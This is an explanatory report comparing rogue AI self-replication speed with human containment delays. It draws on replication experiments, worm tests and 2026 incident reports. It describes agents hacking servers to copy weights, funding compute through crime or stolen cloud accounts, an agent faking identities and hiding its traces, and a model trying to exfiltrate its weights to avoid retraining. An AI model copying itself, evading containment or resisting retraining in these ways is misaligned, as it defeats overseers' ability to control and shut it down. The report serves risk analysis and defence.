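# Rogue AI Self-Replication Speed versus Human-Mediated Containment

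## What are the two speeds being compared?

A rogue AI is an AI system acting outside the control of its developer and operator, for whatever reason. This report compares how fast such a system would spread, if it could copy itself onto machines its developer does not control, with how fast people could contain it. The speed of spread can be measured by the doubling time, which is how long the number of running copies takes to double. The speed of containment can be measured by the response delay, which is the time from the system's first unauthorised act to effective containment, when no new copies appear and the existing ones have stopped running.

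In a hypothetical case, an engineer at an AI company finds on a Saturday morning that a very large file left the company's network overnight. She gives the logs to an advice-only system, an AI that recommends steps but takes no action itself. Within seconds, it identifies the file, the foreign hosting company whose rented machine received it, and the steps to take: revoke two passwords, ask the hosting company to suspend the account, and search for similar accounts elsewhere. Even if all of this is correct, the engineer isn't authorized to revoke the passwords, because services that customers pay for depend on them, and the manager who is authorized is on a plane. The hosting company's abuse desk won't open its mail until Monday, and will then want proof of who is writing. By then, the AI on the rented machine will have had two days to set up a second machine.

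### What a working copy consists of

The file in the example holds the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with that file and suitable hardware can run the model, but the hardware is often harder to get. Large models need graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many multiplications at once, and the weights have to fit into memory that those chips can reach quickly. The weights of a model with 100 billion numbers, at two bytes each, take up 200 gigabytes alone. That is far more than an ordinary laptop's memory can hold, and it usually requires several GPUs working together. Many users therefore rent machines through a cloud account with a provider, a company that sells computing power, storage or access to hosted models. Anyone who has the account's credentials (the passwords, keys or tokens that prove a right of access) can start machines on it and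 add to its bill.

A model's weights can't act on their own. A model takes in text and produces more text, so it needs a harness, the software around it, to run commands or use tools. The loop inside a harness can be simple. In KALW's *An AI agent pitched our newsroom a story* (2026), which the radio station broadcast after an agent called Driel offered it a freelance piece, the software engineer Carl Brown explains that the program prompts the chatbot for a next step, tries whatever comes back and repeats until it runs out of the tokens that pay for its activity. Driel came from iLands, a platform where agents do small paid jobs and go dormant when their tokens are gone. Many of them had been emailing strangers to beg for work, apparently because faulty code wrongly indicated that they were about to run out of tokens. No agent copied itself in that episode, but it suggests how persistent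 an agent running a simple loop can be.

For measuring spread, a copy, which experimenters also call a "replica", is a working duplicate of the weights, harness and instructions running on another machine. Weights stored on a machine with no GPU do not count, and neither does a second harness with no model to call. Each time a copy produces a working copy on another machine, the chain advances by one hop.

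Many agents in ordinary use don't hold the model's weights. The harness runs on some machine, sends text over the internet to a model on the developer's servers, and acts on the reply. If the developer refuses requests from an account, every harness that relies on that account stops getting answers, however many machines the harness has reached. Somebody has to notice the problem first, and an agent with a second credential might switch to another company's model, but the developer can act without anyone else's permission.

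An agent that holds its own weights does not depend on the developer's servers. If it runs on another company's hardware, the developer can no longer shut it down without asking that company, and if copies sit with five providers, the developer has to convince five companies. Each company can cut off its own machines whenever it likes, provided it knows which ones to look at. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from new technology, therefore goes too far, taken literally, when he says in Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure* (2026) that a system outside the developer's control has "no one to turn you off". His reasoning is that either the AI pays for the service itself or the people who pay do not know that it is there.

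In the same article, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, calls it "completely unrealistic" at present to imagine a model popping up in one country as fast as people shut it down in another. The most capable models need massive data centres, and very little of the world's computing infrastructure could host them. This objection is strong for the largest models but weaker for smaller ones, which experimenters have already used to produce working copies on test machines. If only a few places can host a model, responders also have only a few places to search, which should make containment faster.

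### Breaking in, breaking out and full escape

News reports in 2026 have used "escape" and "rogue" for quite different events. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, distinguishes four. Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to someone else's system, as human criminals do every day. Breaking out means getting past the limits of the closed environment where the developer runs or tests the AI. Both have happened. He calls the other two, full escape and insider infiltration, hypothetical "but perhaps nearby". "Full escape" seems to describe the event in the invented case, where the AI keeps running somewhere its developer cannot reach. "Insider infiltration" seems to mean that an AI works against an organisation from a trusted position within it, which raises different problems from copying.

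The summer's incidents show that AI agents can break into other systems without first escaping a test environment. Of the incidents known by early August, only the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, involved both, according to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*. In that attack, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and then into another firm's servers. In other cases, an outside testing firm, Irregular, had mistakenly given models from OpenAI and Anthropic internet access, and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had given its agents access on purpose. The agents in these cases had no barrier to break through before they started doing harm.

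If full escape is still hypothetical, nobody has observed the speed of self-replication outside a test, so estimates have to come from experiments and calculation. There is better evidence on response times, because people have responded to several real incidents, though none in which a model was multiplying across providers. People disagree about how soon that might change. Gulf News reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks a swarm of AI agents could be able to take over the internet in as little as six to twelve months. Thickstun thinks this is unlikely any time soon.

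### The six stages of a response

A response delay has six parts, which require different kinds of work. In the table below, "thinking" means reasoning about information someone already has, and "acting" means anything that requires access, authority or physical presence.

| Stage | What it involves in the invented case | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Monitoring records the transfer and the engineer looks at it | Mixed: collecting the logs is acting, reading them is thinking |
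| Identifying | She works out what left, which credentials were involved and where the file went | Thinking, once the evidence is in hand |
| Deciding | She chooses which steps to take, given the damage each would do | Thinking |
| Authorising | The manager accepts responsibility for interrupting customers' services | Acting |
| Carrying out | Staff revoke the passwords; the hosting company suspends the account | Acting |
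| Checking | Staff at both companies confirm that nothing still runs and look for other copies | Mixed: gathering evidence is acting, interpreting it is thinking |

Revocation, which means making a credential invalid, belongs to the fifth stage, although people often talk about it as if it were the whole response. The stages can also overlap or repeat. A team may cut off one account while it is still identifying the next, and it returns to the second stage if a check finds a missed copy.

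Noticing the problem can take up much of the response time. In every incident that Transformer reviewed, the people responsible took at least several days to detect the unwanted behaviour, and in some cases weeks or months. Even a fast adviser does not shorten this step unless it is already reading the logs, because people cannot ask about an event they have not noticed.

Suppose, using made-up figures, that containment takes 24 hours: nine for noticing, three for identifying, one for deciding, three for authorising, six for carrying out and two for checking. An adviser that identified and decided instantly would reduce the total to 20 hours. Suppose also that the number of copies starts at one and doubles every four hours until containment takes effect. There would be 64 copies after 24 hours and 32 after 20, so the adviser would halve the number of copies, which is a worthwhile gain. Further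 improving the adviser's speed or intelligence could not shorten the remaining 20 hours unless it changed how people handled the other four stages.

### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

The idea of an AI that only advises is much older than the present incidents. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) studied an oracle AI, which "does not act in the world except by answering questions", as a way of controlling a system more intelligent than people. It found that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) described two other types alongside the oracle. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts autonomously in the world, possibly in pursuit of long-range objectives.

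In the invented case, an oracle would tell the engineer which account to suspend. A genie would suspend it on her instruction and then wait. A sovereign would have watched the network all night and suspended the account before she woke up. The three need not differ in intelligence, but they do differ in how many of the six stages wait for a person. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, reports Bostrom's view that each type could more or less emulate the others and that they represent different approaches to the problem of control.

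That summary adds its own comment that checking in with an AI once a day would add little delay, but requiring a person to understand every decision before the AI went ahead could make the work very slow. Containment is closer to the second case, since each revocation may break something other people rely on, and someone has to judge whether the damage is acceptable.

Letting the adviser act would give an AI the power to suspend accounts and stop machines at several providers, which is just the sort of access that people fear in a rogue one. Bostrom's chapter similarly treats a genie as apparently more dangerous than an oracle because it has greater access to the world. Pre-authorisation is a more modest option. It gives permission in advance to take a set step when stated conditions are met, so ordinary software or a junior employee on the night shift can revoke a credential without waking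 anyone. Authorisation then happens before the incident, and no AI needs to be given the power to suspend accounts or stop machines.

### The dispute over the word "rogue"

Several researchers think the word "rogue" misdescribes what happened in 2026. "AI agents did exactly what they were trained to do," Vishal Misra, a professor of computing at Columbia University, told Gulf News. He said that the closed environments were extremely lax and that the agents communicated with one another because training had rewarded them for it. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, calls the Hugging Face attack negligence. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) makes the same complaint about Anthropic's agents and warns that describing complicated systems in such language is risky. Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?*,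 points out that talk of AI "going rogue" refers to one very specific type of system and that the frightening word "swarm" has a relatively mundane explanation.

The critics have a strong case about goals, since people had set the tasks and no incident requires assuming that an agent had formed an ambition of its own. Their case is weaker when they extend it to conduct, because an agent can pursue an assigned goal by means that nobody assigned. In the AI Security Institute's tests, according to Transformer, one agent invented several identities to persuade the maintainer of a software project to accept malicious code. When someone raised the alarm, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The institute said the autonomy and deception in its tests appeared "without specific prompting".

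Paul Christiano, who formerly led safety work at the US government's main AI agency, takes the opposing side. He now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he speaks for himself. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Wiblin summarises Christiano's lectures as saying that the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same arc as an attempted takeover would. The main things missing were a view of humans as obstacles and the ambition to take over completely. That is a large qualification, and a critic could accept the whole description and still blame the attack on negligence. The two sides disagree about whether better-secured test environments will end such behaviour, or whether training that rewards high scores will produce agents that get better at evading controls.

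Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, take a position between the two camps. They agree with security practitioners that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack and that the incidents are primarily a security problem. But they argue that controlling AI agents remains an unsolved problem, because methods that work now will fail against more capable agents unless companies invest in better ones.

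Much of this doesn't need to be settled to compare the two speeds. A computer worm spreads without having any goals. An agent might copy itself because more machines would help it finish an assigned task, or because it is trying to survive. Either way, its doubling time depends on file transfers, available GPUs and working credentials, and the engineer in the invented case has to make the same phone calls. The definition of "rogue" above therefore doesn't specify a motive.

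An agent's motive could still affect how long the calls take to have any effect. An agent chasing a test score may have no reason to continue once the test is over, but one that treated shutdown as an obstacle would have reason to hide its copies, so noticing and checking would both take longer. The agents of 2026 attracted wide attention while they were still "incompetent at hiding their traces", which Kapoor and Narayanan count as support for their view that AI progress is gradual. This is also a reason for caution about the response times recorded so far, because people achieved them against agents that were comparatively easy to find.

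## How long does an AI take to make one working copy of itself?

AI agents took 30 to 60 minutes to make each working copy in tests at Palisade Research, an AI safety group (Air, Volkov and colleagues, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, 2026). The researchers instructed the agents to break into deliberately weak servers and install a model there. Most attempts failed, so the average time per copy, counting the failures, is longer than an hour. An agent tested on more varied targets was far slower and needed about five days to reach half of a 33-machine network (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, 2026).

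### The five steps of a copy

An agent that holds its own weights has to do five things to make a copy:

1. Gain control of another machine, by breaking in or by renting it.
2. Move the weights there.
3. Install the harness and the software that runs the model.
4. Start the model, which involves loading the weights into the memory of the machine's GPUs.
5. Check that the new model answers.

Moving the weights is the only step whose duration is simple to calculate. It is the file size divided by the connection speed. The largest model in the Palisade tests takes up about 119 gigabytes (GB), or 952 gigabits at eight bits per byte, so moving it over a connection of one gigabit per second (1 Gbit/s) takes about 16 minutes. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would fill a terabyte (1,000 GB) and take about 2.2 hours to move at the same speed.

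| Size of the weights | At 0.1 Gbit/s | At 1 Gbit/s | At 10 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 GB (27 billion numbers at two bytes each) | 1 h 12 min | 7 min | 43 s |
| 119 GB (the largest model in the Palisade tests) | 2 h 39 min | 16 min | 1 min 35 s |
| 1,000 GB | 22 h | 2 h 13 min | 13 min |

These are minimum times, because connections between continents often run below their nominal speed. A defender would have the same amount of time to interrupt a transfer. At 1 Gbit/s, a person would need to notice the 119 GB file and cut the connection within 16 minutes. A company that capped outgoing traffic at a tenth of that speed would give its staff more than two and a half hours.

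An agent does not always have to copy the model's weights from the machine it is running on. In some of the Palisade runs, agents worked out that the model was publicly available on Hugging Face and downloaded it from there to the new machine, which nobody had suggested. A developer's limits on its own outgoing traffic cannot prevent such a download, which is only possible if the weights are already public.

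An AI could avoid moving its weights file if it could train a successor instead. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) tested several ways a model might reproduce, including teaching a "child" model from samples of its own output. Small language models can replicate and even evolve, but he concludes that teaching a child is technically and economically infeasible for large models for now, so they still need their weights files.

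How long the other four steps take depends on how well defended the machine is, how fast the model produces text and how many mistakes it makes. There is no formula for this, so it has to be measured in experiments.

### The Palisade experiment

Each standard run used one GPU server with two containers, which are sealed-off software environments that behave like separate machines. One container held the agent's harness and a set of model weights. The other ran a web application with a single security flaw that the researchers had built in. The researchers prompted the agent once to break in, obtain login details and set up the model and its harness in the second container, then gave it no further help. With the open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, the agent that broke in handed the copying to a second agent. The researchers split the work to keep either agent from running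 out of working memory for text, though this still happened in some runs.

Air and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments with 22 versions of the prompt. They counted a run as a success if the newly installed model answered requests. Several models refused to take part in many of the runs, and the researchers excluded those runs from their success rates. The last column below counts them as failures, since a refusal produces no copy. Alibaba makes the Qwen models, Anthropic makes Claude and OpenAI makes GPT.

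| Model running the agent | Weights it installed | Successes in runs without a refusal | Success rate | Rate including refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 of 47 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 4 of 31 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 0 of 25 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 29 of 36 | 81% | 72% |
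| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 6 of 37 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 2 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 12 of 36 | 33% | 15% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 0 of 85 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 0 of 47 | 0% | 0% |

The Claude and GPT agents installed copies of Qwen, not of themselves. Their own weights stay on their developers' servers, so the researchers gave them Qwen's. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that the success rate "jumped from 6 to 81 percent" in one year. Those figures compare how often Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 could break into an easy server and set up another company's model. To copy itself, Opus 4.6 would first have to obtain its own weights from Anthropic and then find hardware that could run them.

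Only the Qwen runs produced copies of the AI doing the copying. Qwen3.6-27B, the smallest of the Qwen models, had the best rate at 33%, the same as GPT-5.4's. The samples are small, and with 16 successes in 48 runs, Qwen3.6-27B's true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 22% and 47%. Its smaller file also moves faster. The model runs on a single A100, a data-centre GPU that costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent.

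### Three hops in 2 hours 41 minutes

Air and colleagues also tested a chain of copies outside the laboratory set-up. They rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, built a different security flaw into each of the last three, and gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on the first. At each hop, the agent broke into the next machine, moved its weights and harness there, passed on the prompt and launched the new copy, which then attacked the following machine. Three hops took 2 hours 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each. The researchers then stopped the experiment, although the last copy could have continued.

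If the connections ran at 1 Gbit/s and the weights took up 54 GB, the transfer took only about 7 of those 54 minutes, so a faster network would have saved very little time. Most of the time would have gone on finding the flaw, installing software and getting the model to run. An agent could do all of these faster if it made fewer mistakes or produced text more quickly.

The chain shows that three hops in under three hours are possible, but one chain can't show how often an attempt would succeed. The laboratory version gives a better estimate, because the researchers ran each hop many times. They used the larger Qwen3.5-122B and started each later hop from the saved state of a machine after a successful copy. Leaving out refusals, the first hop succeeded in 19% of runs, the second in 9% (10 of 114) and the third in 6% (6 of 94). The model refused another 327 times at the third hop. Multiplying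 the three rates gives an agent with one attempt at each hop about a 1 in 900 chance of completing all three.

A real agent could try again after a failure. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the agent needs 1/*p* attempts on average, which is about three at a 33% success rate. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, a copy then takes 1.5 to 3 hours on average instead of 30 to 60 minutes. At the third hop's 6% success rate, it takes about 16 attempts, or 8 to 16 hours. The true average could be shorter, because some failures end early and an agent can work on several machines at once. It could also be much longer, because an agent that fails against one machine may keep failing there for the same reason.

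### Where the attempts failed

The researchers recorded how far each run got, and the counts show which steps held the agents up. The table leaves out refusals.

| Model running the agent | Runs | Took full control of the machine | Weights in place | Model started | Model answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 26 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 34 | 29 |
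| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 30 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 | 16 |

Opus 4, released in May 2025, already took control of the machine in every run, but then failed to move the weights in 28 of 36. The whole improvement from 6% to 81% therefore came from the later steps, which are ordinary system administration. Air and colleagues report that most of the open-weight models' failures after the hand-over to the second agent happened because transfers timed out or sessions ran out of working memory, not because the models lacked the ability. Better software around the model could fix both problems.

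Guan and colleagues provide some evidence that ready-made tools can help an AI install copies of itself. Their agent used a smaller model and kept making errors when it tried to install itself, so they gave it tools for packaging and launching its own software. With those tools, it installed a running agent on 88% of the machines it had broken into. The agent needed the model during installation only when a tool failed.

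### Why other tests were slower

The agent in the Toronto-led test was a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself. Guan and colleagues released it 15 times, for seven days each, into an isolated network of servers, office computers and small connected devices. The machines had many different weaknesses, which the agent had to identify. It did so correctly in 82% of attempts but broke in and took full control in only 44%, mostly because the attack code it wrote contained errors. Each target required hundreds of calls to the model, which Guan and colleagues give as the reason the worm took five days to reach half the network.

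The researchers acknowledge that even that pace may be optimistic, because no agent had to set up a model on the machine it had taken over. All the agents shared one pool of GPUs so that the researchers could run several experiments at once on the 30 GPUs they had. The researchers tested the missing step separately, on machines with GPUs attached. Moving the model, starting it and launching the agent all worked in 68.8% of 32 attempts. Most of the 33 machines in the main test had no GPU, so the worm left them with a harness that relied on a model running on another machine, not a full copy.

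The two experiments measured different things. Palisade's 30 to 60 minutes is the time needed to install a full copy, weights included, on a suitable machine with almost no defences. The five days in the Toronto test are mostly the time a weaker model needs to break into machines that each present a new problem. An estimate for a real network should probably combine the slow break-in of the Toronto test with the full installation of the Palisade one.

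Anthropic's Frontier Red Team published a third test in October 2026, warning that small models might be months away from copying themselves across poorly secured household devices. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026), a hostile account that quotes the company's post, reports that only one of the open-weight models tested, GLM-5.2 from the Beijing company Z.ai, completed the whole cycle. It reached all eight machines on a test network in four of five trials. The researchers had made the break-in trivial, and Anthropic called the result an "upper bound on real-world success." The devices were also too small to run GLM-5.2, which worked from another machine and set up a much smaller model, Llama, on the devices it reached. Like Claude in the Palisade runs, it did not copy itself. Mint's *AI Models May No Longer Need Data Centres To Self-Replicate* adds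 that models with under 30 billion parameters can already complete many of the steps, but that completing the full sequence remains the main barrier.

The same research shows how much slow hardware can delay a copy. Anthropic's team networked 15 television boxes, bought for about $55 each, and ran Google's Gemma model across them. The network produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, so a 1,000-token reply would take 43 minutes. If breaking into one new device took 200 such replies, the agent would need almost six days before it had moved or installed anything. Cheap devices are plentiful, but an AI running on them would give people much more time to respond than one running on data-centre GPUs.

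### Earlier results

Early experiments tested the steps one at a time. In 2025, Black, Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models on RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, getting model weights out, installing a copy on new hardware and keeping it running for long periods. They found no credible threat of self-replication at the time, though the models succeeded on many components. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of solving a task within ten tries in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, according to Air and colleagues. They also report that success in the UK AI Security Institute's evaluations rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. These percentages are success rates on separate tasks, not the chance that a model could complete the whole sequence.

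A group at Fudan University in China tested every step except the break-in; the models already had access to the machine that received the copy. The group's paper, *Breaking the Wall of AI Self-Replication*, reports success with more than ten models, some with only 14 billion parameters and small enough to run on a personal computer. Air and colleagues put the group's success rate with one 32-billion-parameter Qwen model at 70%, roughly twice the best rate they later recorded for a Qwen model that also had to break in. The comparison is loose because the models and harnesses differed, but a higher rate without the break-in is unsurprising. An agent with a valid credential for a rented machine can skip the break-in, the step that slowed the Toronto worm most.

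### Were the targets too easy?

Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive cybersecurity specialist, compared the Palisade test environments to "soft jelly". He told The Guardian, in remarks repeated in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, that the outcome might look far less scary in a real company with even a medium level of monitoring. He also doubted that anyone could send 100 GB through a company's network for every new machine without being noticed. Watkins, an outside expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, said that copying a full model is nothing like copying a small worm, and that a system as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not currently replicate because of the resources it needs.

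Air and colleagues concede much of this. Their targets had one easy flaw each and none of the protective layers of a real company's systems. The login details were stored where real applications rarely keep them, and the prompt specified the machine to attack. On the open internet, an agent would have to find a reachable, badly defended server with enough GPU memory, and they think this search is probably the main bottleneck. They reply that models' hacking skills are improving independently, and that their main contribution concerns what happens after a break-in.

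That reply is fair for the success rates of the later steps, which do not depend much on how the agent got in, but it is less convincing for speed. The 30 to 60 minutes include a break-in that the researchers had made easy, so for a defended machine the figure is closer to a minimum than an estimate. The Toronto test has a similar limitation, because its network had no antivirus software, no active firewalls and at least one exploitable weakness on every machine.

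O'Reilly's point about the 100 GB mainly concerns detection, since a conspicuous transfer is no slower than a discreet one but may lead defenders to respond earlier. Air and colleagues answer that companies working with AI move files of this size all the time. A copy can only run on suitable GPUs, so the machines most useful to a rogue AI may well belong to companies where a large model file looks normal. Air and colleagues also argue that copies would appear faster than people could deal with them by hand, and cite the security firm Mandiant's median of ten days to detect an intrusion. However, they did not instruct their own agents to hide.

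### Ability and inclination

All the copying times above come from agents that people had set to work. Nicolas Papernot, who led the Toronto team, told the news agency AFP that the agent can replicate once launched, "but it is launched by a human" (*Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop*, The Standard). Experimenters have used different methods to study whether an AI would copy itself without being told to.

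Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, gave agents an ordinary maintenance job. Each agent ran as a service on a cluster, a group of machines on which shared software starts and stops programs. Its instructions, which did not mention copying, were to keep the service continuously available and to take "appropriate measures" if the number of running instances fell. An automated process then kept removing instances. Of the 21 model variants tested, 18 started at least one new instance in some trials, and seven sometimes created a separate service that the automated process did not touch. Several started far more instances than they needed, and Claude Sonnet 4 exceeded three instances in 90% of trials.

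The paper describes this as behaviour under a threat of termination. A simpler reading is that the agents did what a human administrator might have done with the same instructions. They had permission to use the cluster and could start a new instance there without breaking in. The results are still concerning because the agents treated copying themselves as a normal way to finish a job, and some kept making copies after the job was done.

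Air and colleagues report that Zhang and colleagues got similar results in 2025, when over half of the models they tested tried to replicate under operational pressure on such a cluster. The two studies appear to share several authors and use much the same set-up, so they don't independently confirm each other.

Other experimenters have triggered attempts to move weights by telling a model that its developer would replace or retrain it. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, who trained Claude 3 Opus on documents they had created, which indicated that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. When the experimenters gave it an opportunity, the model tried to take its own weights out in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition.

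The UK AI Security Institute reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even as the models' measured ability rose. Air and colleagues accept that current systems may have no lasting motivation to copy themselves. They expect this to change as developers train agents for longer tasks, because an agent that keeps running and controls more machines is more likely to finish, but their experiment does not test this prediction. The cluster experiments suggest that copying could begin without that motivation if someone tells an agent to keep a service running and gives it the credentials to start new machines.

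## How quickly could one copy become many?

If an AI takes an hour to copy itself, the number of AIs will double every hour only if each one finds another suitable machine in that time. The Palisade chain did not test this, because the researchers supplied the machines and each copy attacked only the next one in line. At 54 minutes per hop, such a chain would grow to 11 working AIs in nine hours, counting the first. If every AI kept making copies at that pace, there would be 1,024 after nine hours, but they would need to find 1,023 more machines with enough GPU memory.

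Finding a new machine can easily take longer than copying the AI onto it. Suppose, with made-up figures, that an AI needs 23 hours to find a machine and one hour to install itself there. The number of copies then doubles once a day and reaches 128 in a week. Halving the installation time would raise that to about 142, while halving the search time would raise it to about 11,000.

An AI can rent machines or break into them, and the number it needs depends on the size of its model. The table below shows how many GPUs with 80 GB of memory each model size needs and what they cost, based on A100 rental prices of $1 to $2 an hour. It leaves out the extra memory a model needs while running.

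| Size of the weights | GPUs per copy | Rent for 1,000 copies for a day | Copies that 1,000 GPUs could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 GB | 1 | $24,000–48,000 | 1,000 |
| 119 GB | 2 | $48,000–96,000 | 500 |
| 1,000 GB | 13 | $312,000–624,000 | 76 |

### Renting machines

Rohlf (2024), in *AI Replication*, rejects AI doom scenarios but considers how an AI might pay for its own computing. He lists freelance writing, programming and rewards for reporting software flaws, and notes that rates too low to support a person might still cover an AI's costs. One large reward for reporting a flaw could pay for several months of computing.

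Whether such income would lead to fast growth depends on how providers charge. A copy on one A100 has to earn $24 to $48 a day to cover its rent. Suppose it earns $10 a day beyond that, and a provider charges $1,000 in advance for another machine. The copy would need 100 days to save enough for a second machine, so the population would double about every 100 days, however quickly the weights could be transferred. If the provider billed by the hour and each new copy covered its rent from the first day, money would hardly slow growth, at least until the copies began competing for the same jobs.

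Crime could bring in much more. Rohlf puts the average ransomware payment, which a victim makes to recover locked files, at about $5 million in 2024. That would rent enough A100s to run 1,000 copies of a 54 GB model for 104 to 208 days. He also expects crime to attract police and security researchers, who would have a reason to trace the money and machines.

Even with money, an AI would need an account with a GPU provider. Providers commonly check a payment card or an identity document, and many cap the number of GPUs on a new account until an employee approves more. With a cap of eight GPUs, 1,000 single-GPU copies would need 125 accounts. Rohlf suggests that an AI could use cryptocurrency instead of a bank account, which would be harder to open without a stolen identity. However, cryptocurrency only helps with providers that accept it and don't ask who is paying. When GPUs are scarce, a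 provider may have none to rent. Shortages would limit the largest models most, since each copy needs a dozen or more GPUs working together.

A stolen cloud account avoids most of these obstacles, because its owner has already passed the checks, pays the bill and may have a large GPU allowance. Guan and colleagues kept their worm from using any cloud accounts or model access keys it found on the machines it broke into, but they warn that a future worm could use both. Copies running on a stolen account could multiply quickly up to its limit, but they would all depend on that account, and an unexpected bill might alert its owner.

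### Seizing machines

A worm runs on machines that other people pay for, so Guan and colleagues put the attacker's cost for each extra infection at zero. The supply of suitable machines is still limited. They estimate that Nvidia, the main maker of data-centre GPUs, shipped 15 to 20 million of them in its four financial years to early 2026, most with at least 80 GB of memory. They divided about $472 billion of data-centre revenue by typical prices of $25,000 to $40,000 per GPU. But at $40,000 each, that revenue would account for only about 12 million GPUs, and part of it came from networking equipment. The true number could be well below their range, though it would still be in the millions.

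Shipment figures don't measure how many of these GPUs are in machines that an outsider could reach and break into. The Palisade researchers thought the main bottleneck would probably be finding such machines. If one in 10,000 of 15 million GPUs were open to attack, there would be 1,500 available, enough for 1,500 copies of a 54 GB model or 115 copies of a 1,000 GB one. Starting from a single copy, the smaller model would run out of GPUs in fewer than 11 doublings, or less than 11 days if the population doubled daily.

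Even a reachable GPU may be busy. A 54 GB model takes up most of an 80 GB GPU's memory, so it won't fit if the owner is already running a large model on it. The AI could stop the owner's work to make room, but the owner would probably notice. It could also wait for the GPU to become free, which would lengthen the search.

### How the Toronto worm grew

The worm test led by the University of Toronto comes closest to measuring how a population grows. Guan and colleagues used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one 80 GB GPU, and they treated five of the network's 33 machines as having GPUs. After seven days, the worm had an agent running on an average of 20.4 machines. Its longest chain averaged 5.1 hops, or about one hop every 33 hours.

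The number of infected machines rose almost linearly at first, then more slowly as the remaining targets became harder to infect. Reaching half the network in five days means about 3.3 machines a day. At that rate, going from one machine to two takes about seven hours, but going from eight to 16 takes almost two and a half days, so the worm had no fixed doubling time.

Worms usually grow exponentially at first, because each new copy helps to attack more machines. This one probably didn't, because its new agents added no computing power for the model. The 15 runs shared 30 GPUs, which gave each run capacity for about ten model requests at once, whether it had taken over two machines or 20. A worm that started with a single GPU might have spread more slowly at first, but it could have sped up with each GPU it captured.

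Some captured GPUs would have added no usable computing power. In the separate GPU test, the worm got its harness running in 93.8% of attempts, but got both the harness and the model running in only 68.8%. Guan and colleagues blame much of the gap on fragile installation software, which better tools could improve.

They also describe the worm as having no single point of failure. If one GPU machine goes down, agents can send their requests to another, and they can break into a cleaned machine again. This works only while the worm still has a GPU somewhere. If defenders switched off the attacker's machine and all five GPU machines, the other 28 machines could hold only harnesses with no model to call. The worm could have made at most five full copies on that network, one on each GPU machine.

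To prevent a real escape, the researchers ran the worm on virtual machines, blocked outgoing traffic and supplied software downloads from a prepared store. Another check stopped the agent from running outside the test environment. They placed these controls beyond the agent's reach because it had sometimes changed its own code after a failed attempt. Guan and colleagues say they gave the agent no tools for hiding, withheld the model's name and won't release the code publicly.

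The network had no internal barriers, so every machine could reach every other. The researchers call this a worst case, and dividing a real network into sections would slow such a worm. They think five days gives defenders useful time to respond, but expect that time to shrink as hardware and models improve.

### Code Red and Slammer

Worms without any AI have spread much faster. The standard measurements come from *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003). Slammer, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software, appeared on 25 January 2003. The number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds during the first minute, and the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Code Red infected over 359,000 machines on 19 July 2001, with the number doubling about every 37 minutes.

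| | Code Red, 2001 | Slammer, 2003 | Toronto worm, 2026 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | About 4 kilobytes | 376 bytes | A harness, plus a model that needs an 80 GB GPU |
| Doubling time | About 37 minutes | 8.5 seconds in the first minute | About 7 hours at first, then over 2 days |
| Machines reached | Over 359,000 in a day | At least 75,000, most within minutes | 20.4 of 33 in seven days |
| What slowed it | Fewer machines left to infect | Overloaded networks | Harder targets, and probably the fixed pool of GPUs |

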